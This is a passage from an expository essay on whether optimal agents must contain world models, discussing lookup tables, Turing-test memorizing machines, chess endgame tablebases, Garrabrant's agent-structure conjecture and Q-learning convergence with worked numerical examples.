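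### When the agent cannot see everything

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent sees the state of the environment. Without that assumption, what the table must contain depends on whether the goals refer to the true state or only to what the agent observes. Cifuentes keeps goals about the true state and finds that the theorem still holds, even for an agent that sees nothing. A blind agent at the lamp machine could bet on the button and then press and pull at random. With no deadline, it would eventually complete its ten tries without knowing when it had done so. Its opening bets would have to be as good as before, so its table would record the 0.7 in the same rows, and the other rows could all contain "act at random". If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an optimal table need not record any transition probabilities.

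Nayebi works with predictions about observations. A *test* is a planned series of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether that result will follow. A single bet at even odds shows only whether the probability is above or below one half, so a table that bets on success might rest on a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the number, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on success and taking a lottery, and varies the lottery's chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95. If the test has a probability of 0.7, an optimal table bets on the test rather than taking the lottery in seven of the ten rows, and the estimate is 0.7. With ten lotteries and no regret, the error is at most 0.05.

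In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead assume that the environment can return to its starting point, so that one can recreate a history and probe the agent there again. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals then encodes a model of what it will observe, and the result still holds if the resets are only approximate. For a table whose rows depend on the history, a reset lets an outside observer query the same rows repeatedly.

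An agent that cannot see the state may have to remember what it has seen. Nayebi's memory theorem concerns an agent whose choices depend on its history only through a memory value. Suppose two histories end with the same observation and leave the agent with the same memory value, but some test calls for opposite bets after them. The agent must treat both cases alike, so it will do badly in at least one. The theorem gives a lower bound on the agent's regret, which grows with how often such pairs occur and how lopsided the bets are.

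For example, the factory's good buttons work with probability 0.7 and its bad ones with probability 0.3. After "success, success, failure", the next press works with probability 0.58, and after three failures, with probability 0.33. A table that lists only the latest result has one row for both histories, because both end in failure, so the agent must make the same bet after each. It does badly after three failures if it bets that the next press will work, and after the mixed record if it bets that the press will fail. The agent's regret, averaged over the two histories, is at least 0.14.

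A table with a separate row for each complete record avoids this. It has eight rows for this bet, each with the right entry, so its regret is zero. Russell and Norvig's table-driven agent works the same way. In Nayebi's terms, its memory value is the history itself, so it never merges two histories and incurs none of the regret that the theorem attributes to merging. The theorem therefore rules out only tables that merge histories that need to be kept separate.

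Nayebi calls the memory that low regret requires "belief-like", but a verbatim record meets the requirement. A verbatim record would also satisfy Wentworth's theorem if the theorem did not require minimal storage. Nayebi also proves that two agents with vanishing regret must have equivalent memories, apart from the labels they use, if neither keeps distinctions that make no difference to any clear-cut bet. That result does not apply to a table with a row for every history, because such a table keeps many of these distinctions.

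## How large a table must be, and when size rules it out

A table with a row for every history avoids the mistakes that come from merging histories, but it has to be enormous. If the agent can receive |O| different observations at each step, there are |O| possible histories after one step, |O|² after two, and so on. A table that covers T steps needs

|O| + |O|² + … + |O|^T

rows. The agent's own actions do not add to the number, because the table fixes them. With ten possible observations and twenty steps, the total is about 1.1 × 10^20. At one bit per row, that would fill about 14 billion gigabytes.

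If the agent is also given a goal, a table that covers every goal needs a row for each one after each history, which multiplies the number of rows again. In Richens and colleagues' work, a goal is a list of conditions. With ten conditions to choose from, there would be 1.1 × 10^20 lists of up to twenty conditions.

Other tables are much smaller. Apart from a few rules about castling and repetition, a chess player can ignore how a position arose, so a table can list positions instead of histories. Pruss (2024) estimates that there are about 10^40 legal positions, while Russell and Norvig estimate that a table of histories would need about 10^154 entries. The 88 opening moves that reveal the lamp machine's transition function fit in 88 bits, and allowing a hundred tries instead of ten raises this only to 808 bits. No sensible limit on size would exclude that table. Size counts against a table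 only when the task has very many situations that need separate rows.

### Tables that would not fit in the universe

Block made a rough estimate for his conversation machine. There are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, he assumed that 10^15 of them make sense, and an hour's test might contain a hundred, which gives 10^1,500 conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted more carefully. He limits each remark to 500 characters, made up mostly of 10,000 common words. The judge can then open the conversation in 3.3 × 10^367 ways, and fifty exchanges lead to a tree with about 10^18,350 nodes. (McDermott gives 10^17,500, which is less than his own figures imply.)

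Much simpler tasks run into the same problem. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque imagines a book, Book A, that lists the sum of every possible series of twenty ten-digit numbers. It would have 10^200 entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. Leaving out most of the entries does not help, because a book with 10^20 of them would cover a randomly chosen series with a probability of only 10^-180. He argues that calling Book A "possible in principle" is vacuous. His Book B is a pamphlet with a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque holds that anyone who memorized it would know how to add.

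*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) calculates how long a conversation a table could sustain. Shieber allows one bit of storage for each Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 metres across, because trying to store a bit in a smaller space would create a black hole. The universe could then hold at most 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are more than 10^200 different conversations of 670 characters, or about 140 words. The table could therefore cover less than a minute of conversation at a normal speaking rate. More storage barely helps, because the number of conversations grows exponentially with their length. If the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, the limit would still be about 800 words.

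A judge can try only a few conversations, and a table could easily cover them. Shieber solves this by choosing the conversations at random. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it handles more than three quarters of k random ones is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for a thousand.

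Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounts for the speed of light. Storage is useless if a signal cannot reach it and return before the conversation ends. This lowers the limit on conversation length from about 37 seconds to about 27, however large the universe is. For a more realistic store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

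None of this refutes Block, who needed only a logically possible machine. He also suggested that it might be physically possible, since its tapes could fit in a space the size of a head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that, according to modern physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. But he grants Block's point about logical possibility, and argues only that in this universe, passing the test makes memorization astronomically unlikely. Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, defend Turing similarly, arguing that his claim had to be true only in the actual world.

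If the claim that capable agents need world models covers every mathematically definable policy, a table with 10^1,500 rows is as good a counterexample as a small one. If the claim covers only agents that people could build, a table too large to exist is not a counterexample, but the claim then needs a premise about size.

Block objected to premises of this kind, such as a requirement that an intelligent machine avoid exponential growth. If the machine only has to postpone the growth until the test is over, a well-compressed version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the growth altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also only postpone it. He added that anyone who accepts such a requirement has conceded that inner workings matter. That concession was awkward for behaviourists but not for people who say that capable agents have explicit models, because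 their claim was about inner workings from the start. They can also require only that the growth be postponed, and state a definite limit.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the table's finite size to prove that some program could hold the conversation. Anyone who thinks machines cannot do this therefore has to argue that every such program would be impossibly large or slow. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that, and language models, which converse at length and are far smaller than any such table, are now evidence against it. He credits Gil Kalai with a variation of the argument, that an efficient program might exist but be impossibly hard to find.

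Aaronson also describes a common view that, to explain how a compact program could converse so well, people would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He finds this view "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to conclude that size decides whether a program has a mind. For world models too, inferring particular internal parts from a program's compactness is the step that needs a proof.

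### A limit on description length

Pruss suggests limiting the machine in a Turing test to about ten times the memory of a person. Turing guessed that a machine would need only 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. Altair also proposes a size limit in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, but the aim there is to prove a theorem about agent structure, by which Altair means a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values.

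The proposal starts with a class of policies and a class of environments. One runs every policy in every environment for T steps, keeps the policies whose overall performance is close enough to the ideal, and then discards any whose description is longer than L bits.

Suppose L is eight billion bits, or one gigabyte. With ten possible observations and one bit per row, a table of histories needs 1.1 billion bits for nine steps and 11 billion for ten, so the cap rules out complete tables for ten or more steps. A program that calculates its actions need not grow with T. If a long table has a short equivalent, that equivalent can pass the filter, and Altair expects that "the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the shorter policy".

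Altair hopes to find a formula for the least agent structure that a surviving policy could have, given T, L and the shortfall in performance. The scale runs from about zero for a table to one for an ideal agent. Ideally, this minimum would approach one as T grows and L and the shortfall shrink. L must stay above the length of some ideal agent, or there might be no good policies left.

Altair describes this as "still not a conjecture" because nobody has defined most of the quantities in it, including the degree of agent structure. It may also be false, if some policies perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure. As a second filter, Altair suggests testing policies in a wider class of environments, where a finite table would lack some of the rows it needed.

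### How many correct answers rule out a table

Harwood proves a more modest result in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. He asks whether a program of known length that has answered N questions correctly could be a table. His table has N rows, each with an input and an output. It can store short codewords instead of the full strings and use a separate routine to translate between them, but every entry needs a codeword.

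The program must also be able to tell where each codeword ends. The Kraft–McMillan inequality states that if a binary code allows this, and its codewords have lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, then

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1.

One can think of this as a budget. A one-bit codeword uses up half of it, and a two-bit codeword a quarter. Suppose all the inputs and outputs are different, so the table needs 2N codewords. If they all have the same length, each can use at most 1/(2N) of the budget, so each must have at least log₂(2N) bits. Varying the lengths does not reduce the total, because shortening one codeword by a bit uses up twice as much of the budget as lengthening another by a bit releases. The table therefore takes up at least

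2N log₂(2N)

bits. Seventy rows need at least 998 bits, and 71 need 1,015. So if a 1,000-bit program gives 71 correct answers, it is not a table of this kind.

In practice fewer answers might be enough, since the search and translation routines also take up space. Repeated outputs raise the number needed, because common entries can have shorter codewords. For yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer, it takes 104 correct answers to rule out a table in a 1,000-bit program.

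Harwood's "hard bound" holds only if the whole table uses a single code. Inputs and outputs alternate, so an entry's position determines its column, and a program could use a different code for each column. Each codeword would then need only log₂ N bits, and the threshold would rise from 71 answers to 80. The table for addition modulo 113 already saves space this way, taking up about 268,000 bits, which is less than the minimum of about 287,000 given by Harwood's formula.

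### Tables without stored inputs, and programs that are partly tables

A program can save more space by not storing the inputs. If it lists the answers for addition modulo 113 in a fixed order, starting with 0 + 0 and 0 + 1, it can calculate the position of any answer from its inputs. The list takes about 89,000 bits, a third of the size of the full table.

This would waste space if the inputs were a few strings scattered among a vast number of possible ones, but the program could then use a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a long input into a short number. A suitable hash function would give each of 71 inputs its own position in a list of outputs. The codewords for 71 different outputs take up about 440 bits, so the list could fit in a 1,000-bit program if the other routines were short enough.

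Harwood defines a table as storing a representation of each input, so neither list qualifies, though many people would call them tables. A reader of his post who raised the hashing problem suggested counting distinct outputs instead, and Harwood agreed that this count is the one that matters for ruling out a table anywhere in the program. By that count, it takes 141 different correct answers to exceed 1,000 bits. For yes/no questions, a list without inputs needs only one bit per answer, so it takes about a thousand answers to reach that size.

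Levesque's other books show that the transition from looking up to calculating can also be gradual. Book B adds the twenty numbers with 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries. Book D handles two digits at a time, with 300 lookups in a table of 10,000. Book C handles all ten digits at once, using a device that stores 10^20 sums, about the most he thought anyone could build at the time. Levesque counts all three methods as adding. But he says that someone who could only look up the sum of two ten-digit numbers, in a single step, would not know how to add. For him the difference is whether the method extends easily to longer lists and larger numbers.

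Block thought his machine might be feasible as a hybrid that combined a few small trees with tricks like those in ELIZA, an early chatbot. He reasoned that most people get bored in a long conversation and lose track of it, so a hybrid might match them. McDermott objects that the tricks would then produce the behavior that the table was supposed to produce. If the judge mentions that his name is Pradeep, a pure table needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for every possible name. A program that stores the name in a variable needs only one copy, but it is no longer just a table. McDermott adds that nobody has found a short list of such tricks that would pass the test.

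Ruling out a pure table does not establish that a program has a world model. Suppose an agent sees twenty presses of one of the factory's buttons and must then bet on whether the button is good. There are 1,048,576 possible records, but only the number of successes matters, so the agent can count them and look up its bet in a table with 21 rows. This program is far smaller than a table of records, yet no part of it predicts whether a press will work. Harwood's bound does not even show that a program is calculating the right function, since a different function could give the same answers to the questions tested.

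### Functions with no short program

A size limit favours calculation over tables only if a shorter program can do the same job, and for most functions no program is much shorter than a list of the answers. For example, a function that gives a yes or no answer for each string of 20 bits has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a list of its answers takes up 1,048,576 bits, and there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Each program computes only one function, and there are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these functions can have a program more than ten bits shorter than its list.

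Claude Shannon proved a similar result for circuits in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). Its modern form concerns networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. Beame and Sabharwal (2004) state that almost every yes/no function of n bits needs at least about 2^n/n gates. They also give a 1965 theorem by Lupanov that about this many gates are enough for any function. The description of such a circuit is not much shorter than a table, because it must specify which gates feed into each gate, and that takes about 2n bits per gate.

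The proof compares the number of circuits with the number of functions. *Tight bounds for circuits and counting arguments* shows that fewer than 2^(3s log₂ s) circuits have s gates, while 2^(2^n) functions take n bits as input. Circuits with a quarter of Shannon's number of gates can therefore compute at most one function in 2^(2^(n−2)). When n is 20, at most one function in 2^262,144 has a circuit with 13,107 gates or fewer.

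The size argument assumes that the task is compressible, meaning that a program much shorter than the table can give the same answers. If an independent coin toss had settled the right action after each history, a table would almost certainly be about as short as any policy that always chose correctly. Altair's cap would then be useless, since any L large enough to admit a perfect policy would also admit the table, give or take a few bits.

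Many tasks meet this condition. If an environment has a short transition function and the goal is easy to state, a short program can follow an optimal policy by working out the results of every possible plan and taking the first action of the best one. The program hardly grows with the number of steps, while a table of histories grows exponentially, so for a long enough task the table is longer. But the program may take impossibly long to run. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that a lookup table, given enough memory, reduces computation to a minimum. An agent that has to act quickly may therefore do better to store some of its answers, even when a much shorter program could work them out.

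## Where the entries of a good table come from

The answers stored in a lookup table have to come from somewhere. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, used this point to defend the idea that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He argued that a giant lookup table is not directly a counterexample, because the only way to find one that behaves like an agent might be to search for it with something built like an agent. A program that prints every possible table doesn't remove the need for a search, since someone still has to pick out the table that behaves like an agent. His full conjecture is that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever brought it to the observer's attention.

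Garrabrant suggested that "agent-like architecture" might mean having a world model and a goal, and searching for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He left most of these words undefined, and mostly expected that no definitions would make the conjecture true, useful and faithful to the original idea.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) makes a related argument about consciousness. He imagines a table of everything a certain person's brain would do in response to any input, including writing papers about consciousness. Nearly all tables of that size would produce gibberish, so he asks how this one was selected. If someone calculated the entries from a description of a brain, the table is like a mobile phone that talks about consciousness because there is a person on the other end of the line. If someone made every possible table and deliberately picked the right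 one, the source is whatever guided the choice. If a philosopher insists that the table was picked by pure luck, the source is the philosopher, who specified the table by imagining what a conscious person would say.

The phone comparison is misleading in one respect. A person on the phone can answer a question that nobody foresaw, but whoever filled in a finished table can't. The table is more like a recorded lecture, which is good evidence that there was once a lecturer.

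Under a ground rule McDermott sets for discussing tables and the Turing test, sentient beings must not have created the table by acting out all the responses. Block's machine would break this rule because people wrote its entries by imagining his aunt's replies.

### A table that exists: chess endgames

An endgame tablebase lists the result of best play for every chess position with a small number of pieces. Programs fill it in by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from the end of the game.

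1. The program goes through all the positions and marks those in which Black is checkmated.
2. It takes back White's last move from each marked position, in every possible way. White wins from every position this produces.
3. From each of those wins, it takes back Black's previous move. Black might have had something better, so the program checks all of Black's moves. It marks the position as lost only if every one of them leads to a win for White.
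4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, moving further from checkmate each time, until it finds nothing new. The remaining positions are draws.

For example, with White's king on c6, Black is checkmated if the black king is on b8 and White's queen is on b7, or if the black king is on d8 and the queen is on d7. In both cases the queen could have come from h7, and before that the black king could have come from c8. From c8 Black can only move to b8 or d8, so the position is lost. Taking back White's king move from c5 to c6 then gives a position that White wins in two moves.

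In *Tablebase suggestion*, a forum discussion with Halbersma (2026), Ronald de Man, who wrote the generator for the widely used Syzygy tablebases, calls the backward steps "unmoving" and the check on Black's alternatives verification. Captures and promotions lead to positions in other tables, so the program must complete those tables first. *Op1*, an article from the free chess site Lichess, explains that to get every position right for a rook and three pawns against a rook and one pawn, a program must also generate 175 eight-piece endings that promotions could lead to.

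Bojun Guo finished the seven-piece Syzygy tables in 2018 after five months of computing. Revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that they cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. There are about ninety times as many eight-piece positions. Lichess offers 69 terabytes of tables covering 1.3 percent of them and does not expect a full set soon.

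In the positions they cover, the seven-piece tables allow play that never gives up a win or a draw, even under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. In one position, if that rule is ignored, White needs 1,034 half-moves to force a winning capture. A program using the tables can play that line to the end while looking only one move ahead.

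A program using the Syzygy tables does have to look one move ahead, because the tables store results and distances instead of moves. To choose a move, it uses the rules of chess to list the legal ones, then looks up the position each would lead to. Reading an entry can also take some calculation. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues explain in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* that Syzygy saves space by often storing something other than the true result where captures are possible, and recovers the true result with a small search through the captures.

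A table that stored a good move for every position would make both calculations unnecessary. At two bytes per move, it would take up about 850 terabytes before compression. It would play as well as the original, but only the table's generator would have applied the rules.

The generator closely fits Garrabrant's description because it has an exact model of the game, a goal, and a search for moves that reach the goal. So a real table, far too large for anyone to fill in by luck, does have agent-like architecture in its history. But the table of moves would still be a counterexample to the claim that an agent that plays perfectly has an explicit model, because that claim is about what is inside the agent now, and Garrabrant defends only a claim about the table's origin.

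### Luck, trial and error, and wasps

Even the claim about origins fails for small tables. The thermostat with three kinds of weather has 27 possible tables, and two of them always keep the room comfortable. Filling in the rows at random would produce one of those two about one time in fourteen. Luck stops being a plausible explanation as tables grow. For example, tossing a coin for each of the 88 rows that reveal the lamp machine's transition function would get them all right about once in 3 × 10^26 attempts.

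Yudkowsky concedes that a table produced by pure chance would not be conscious, however good the text it produced. Claims about encoded models, by contrast, don't depend on history. If coin tosses happened to produce the right 88 rows, anyone could calculate the same probabilities from them as from rows that a planner had filled in. But nobody would have reason to trust the result before seeing the agent perform well.

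Trial and error is a more serious problem for the conjecture, because it can fill in large tables. To fill in the row for the bet on at most six successes in ten tries, someone could play that bet a hundred times with each opening action, win about 35 times with one and 65 with the other, and write down the better action. Doing this for all 88 rows takes 17,600 bets. The person only needs to know which bets won, and doesn't have to estimate how often the button works or predict anything. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, fills in tables more efficiently, and it too learns from results without a transition function.

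This procedure has a goal and includes a search, but it uses the real lamp machine where planning would use a model. If "world model" means something that makes predictions, no world model was used to produce the finished table. The conjecture then holds only if the lamp machine counts as a model of itself, or if whoever set up the bets had a world model in mind. But that person need not have known anything about the button.

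Natural selection also works by trial and error, and a commenter asked Garrabrant about one of its products, the Sphex wasp. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside, and then pulls it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, and she repeated this forty times. The commenter asked whether the wasp is not an agent or is part of a larger agent that did its searching in her ancestors' environment.

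Garrabrant wanted his definition to be general enough to include evolution, but he thought that evolution alone might not get much further than Sphex-like behaviour without producing creatures that do some searching of their own. This suggestion is more useful than the original conjecture because it implies that behaviour beyond a certain level requires something inside the creature, though he did not say where that level is.

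Real wasps behave less like tables than the one in the story. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how cognitive scientists kept repeating the anecdote and leaving out the rest of the evidence. Fabre himself found another colony in which the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few repetitions. In a study published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving the prey up to fifteen times. Twelve went back into the burrow every time, ten broke the pattern, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought even the repetition was probably useful, because prey easily gets stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards.

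Breaking the pattern doesn't show that a wasp has a model, either. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that the more flexible wasps might just have been following higher-level rules about when to skip a step. A table whose rows depend on the history could also skip a step, with an entry such as "cricket moved three times: drag it straight in".

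### Could the conjecture turn out to be false?

The commenter who brought up the wasp also saw how the conjecture could become empty. If a world model can be anything that shares information with the environment, and a search can be any process that provides information about outcomes, then any reliable success must depend on both. Another commenter listed what agent-like behaviour needs: information about the surroundings, information about the effects of actions, a way to use both to choose actions, and a tendency to carry out the choice. The information might come from experience or be built into the design, as in a lookup table. The same commenter found the claim almost trivial, as if it were a tautology.

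Including the causal history makes the problem worse. People write programs, and evolution produced people, so a table full of random entries also has agent-like architecture somewhere in its past, as does anything else people make. If useless tables meet the condition as easily as good ones, the condition can't explain why the good ones work. The clause about the observer's attention also prevents any imagined table from counting against the conjecture, because anyone who describes a good table has already picked it out.

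Yudkowsky's question suggests a stricter version, in which the process must explain why the table has these entries and not others. There are 2^88 ways to fill in 88 two-way rows, so picking one table takes 88 bits of selection. All of them came from the 17,600 bets, and none from the engineers who built the computer. This version of the conjecture could be false, since a process might provide the selection without having a model. If a model has to make predictions, the stricter version looks false, because trial and error seems to provide the selection without one. With a looser definition of a model it is safe, but it amounts to little more than the claim that good tables don't usually arise by chance.

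Another reply to Garrabrant proposed that every short proof that something behaves like an agent will point to an agent-like architecture. This is somewhat plausible for tablebases, since the short proof that a tablebase plays perfectly describes retrograde analysis, while the long one checks hundreds of trillions of positions. But any proof that a table plays chess well must mention the rules of chess, because they define playing well. The proof could therefore contain a model of the environment even if the table's entries came from coin tosses.

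### What to expect when the environment changes

Suppose someone rewires the lamp machine so that the lever turns the lamp on and the button turns it off. An agent that plans with an explicit model and updates it from experience should start pulling the lever after a few failures. A planner that never revises its model will keep pressing the button, but it is easier to repair than a table. Once someone corrects its transition function, the planner can pursue every goal again, whereas someone repairing a table has to find and change every row that the rewiring affects.

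If the model exists only in the table's history, we should expect the agent to carry on as before when conditions change. *The Road to Wanting* gives the example of a thermostat that keeps running the heater however hot the house gets, because its thermometer is stuck at 67°F. The engineer who designed it had predicted what the heater would do, but the thermostat itself contains no prediction that could turn out wrong. The supplement advises keeping the engineer's planning separate from what the device does, which counts against treating a table's history as part of the agent.

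Chess has had changes of this kind. A win with two bishops against a knight can take up to 66 moves without a capture, longer than the fifty-move rule allows. The international chess federation raised the limit to 75 moves for this ending and a few others in 1988, then returned it to 50 in 1992. So the longest of these wins were draws before 1988, wins for four years, and draws again afterwards. Syzygy labels them as wins that the fifty-move rule turns into draws, a label that would have been wrong during those four years. Gomboc and colleagues note that the older Nalimov tables lack full information about the rule, so a program relying on them could head for a win that its opponent can turn into a draw.

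Some situations have no entry. The Syzygy chess endgame tables leave out positions in which a player may still castle, according to *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the documentation for the python-chess programming library. Erik Pogosyants once composed a puzzle that ends with White castling to give checkmate. A tablebase found a different win, in 33 moves, but not his.

Performance can recover only if the process that filled in the table is still available. The Syzygy generator's source code can also produce tables for other games, including giveaway chess, where the aim is to lose all one's pieces. If the rules of chess changed, the programmers could edit the generator and run it again. On de Man's computer, a generator can fill in the table for king, queen and rook against the same pieces in 75 seconds, though a new seven-piece set might again take months. Someone filling in the lamp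 machine's table by trial and error could repeat the 17,600 bets without knowing what had changed. A wasp that cannot learn could not recover, though natural selection might change her descendants.

The version about the observer's attention gives the least guidance. If someone tried many tables and kept one because it passed a test, its success is evidence about cases that use the entries the test covered, but it gives no particular reason to expect the right action in any other row.

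## Reinforcement learning that becomes optimal without a model

Reinforcement learning automates the kind of trial and error that can fill in the lamp machine's 88 rows. An agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The classic model-free method is Q-learning, from Christopher Watkins's 1989 doctoral thesis. In its basic form, the agent fills in a lookup table as it learns. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the table becomes optimal, and stressed that agents can learn this way "without requiring them to build maps of the domains".

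### How the table learns

The table has one entry for each pair of state and action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below one. To act, the agent looks up its current state and takes the action with the highest entry. That entry is also the value of the state, V(s).

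After each step the agent has a reward r and a new state s′, and it changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ V(s′)).

The expression in the last bracket is a new estimate based on what just happened. The learning rate α determines how far the entry moves towards it.

Suppose the lamp machine gives one point for every step that begins with the lamp on, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. Partway through learning, the agent's highest entry is 4 with the lamp off, for pressing the button, and 6 with the lamp on. The agent presses the button and the lamp turns on. The step began with the lamp off, so the reward is zero and the fresh estimate is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The entry for pressing the button rises to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 4.14. If the lamp had stayed off, the fresh estimate would have been 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the entry would have fallen to 3.96.

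The agent keeps no record of whether the press worked. The button's reliability matters only because it determines how often the entry goes up and how often it goes down. In the end, the entries settle at these values:

| Lamp | Press | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 8.63 | 7.77 |
| On | 10 | 8.77 |

The entry's rises and falls balance at 8.63, because seven attempts in ten succeed and move it towards 9, while the other three fail and move it towards 7.77.

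Watkins and Dayan proved that the entries converge to the correct values with probability one under four conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, its rewards have an upper and lower limit, and its transition probabilities and average rewards depend only on the current state and action.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualifies, while a constant rate of 0.1 does not.
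- The agent stores its values in a lookup table. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

The rule about learning rates lets the agent recover from any starting values while the effect of chance shrinks toward zero. The theorem does not establish how long this takes, and it does not cover versions of Q-learning that replace the table with a neural network.

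Watkins and Dayan's proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card lists the state, action, reward and next state of one step, and the latest card is on top of the stack. To play an action in some state, the player goes down the stack to the first card that matches both and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and moves to its next state, with only the cards below still in play. On tails, the player throws the card away and looks for the next match. The proof shows that the table's entries always equal the best achievable values in this game, and that the game's probabilities approach those of the real environment as the stack grows.

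So the proof uses a model built from the agent's experience, but the agent itself keeps no cards. Watkins and Dayan add that the difference is one of degree. An agent that kept its cards and replayed them endlessly would learn the best policy for the transition frequencies it had observed, just like an agent that estimates a model and plans with it. Most algorithms in this family now keep a record of past steps, called a replay buffer. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) describes this buffer as a primitive model that works as a lookup table, which can return the next state stored with the closest match to a given state and action.

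Without a replay buffer, the agent stores far fewer numbers than a transition function contains. With |S| states and |A| actions, the table has |S||A| entries, while the transition function has |S|²|A| probabilities. The environment in the experiment by Richens and colleagues has 20 states and 5 actions, so the table has 100 entries and the transition function has 2,000 probabilities. Of these, 1,900 are free to vary, because the probabilities for each state and action must add up to one. In general, 100 numbers cannot determine 1,900 others, so different environments can have the same table.

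### Two buildings with the same table

Suppose a courier robot in the lobby of an office building can take the lift or the stairs. The lift takes it at random to the red office or the blue office, and the stairs lead to the green office. In any office, it can only deliver its parcel, which ends the task. A delivery earns 10 points in the red and blue offices and 6 in the green one. The lift goes to the red office with probability 0.9 in one building, Northgate, and 0.2 in another, Southgate.

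If γ is again 0.9, taking the lift is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10) = 9 in Northgate and 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10) = 9 in Southgate. The other entries do not depend on the lift, so the optimal tables are identical. A robot that had learned the optimal table in one building could use it unchanged in the other, and nobody could tell from the table where the robot had trained. Like the table that only lights the lamp, this one is optimal at its single task without encoding the transition function.

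Now suppose the blue office cuts its payment to 2 points.

| State and action | Both buildings, before | Northgate, after | Southgate, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red office, deliver | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Blue office, deliver | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Green office, deliver | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lobby, lift | 9 | 8.28 | 3.24 |
| Lobby, stairs | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Two entries are now wrong. The robot has to visit the blue office to correct the first. It then has to ride the lift many more times to correct the second, since each ride shows it only one of the two outcomes. In Southgate it should switch to the stairs, but it will keep taking the lift until the second entry falls below 5.4. A robot with a transition function could calculate the 3.24 as soon as it was told about the new payment. The old table alone isn't enough for that calculation, because a value of 9 is consistent with any odds.

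Richard Sutton designed an architecture called Dyna-Q to get the benefits of learning both with and without a model. It makes Q-learning updates from real experience, learns a model at the same time, and makes further updates from steps simulated in the model. Sutton reported that such agents are easy to adapt to changing environments.

The courier also shows why one should be careful about inferring a world model from an agent's values. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes tests of a model-free agent in the survival game Crafter, in which the researchers changed only one feature of a state and recorded how the agent's estimate of its future reward changed. They conclude that after long training the agent's value function forms a world model. But the courier's values would also respond sensibly to such a test. Moving the robot from the green office to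 the red one raises the value from 6 to 10, whichever building it trained in. Sensible responses show that an agent's values reflect what matters for its reward, but those values may leave much of the transition function undetermined.

### When values reveal the transition function

The change in payment made the robot's old table useless, but it also makes the relearned table more informative. Suppose someone who knows that the lift goes only to the red or blue office finds the value 8.28 in the relearned table. If p is the probability that the lift goes to the red office, then 0.9 × (10p + 2(1 − p)) = 8.28, so p is 0.9 and the robot is in Northgate.

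The same reasoning works in general. Suppose an agent has learned correct value tables for several reward functions in one environment. For the reward function labelled g, every entry satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what follows. One can rearrange it as

Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_g(s′) = (Q_g(s, a) − r_g(s, a)) / γ,

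where the sum runs over all next states s′. If the reward function and discount factor are known, the only unknowns are the |S| probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Each reward function therefore gives one linear equation for each pair of state and action. Another equation says that the probabilities add up to one.

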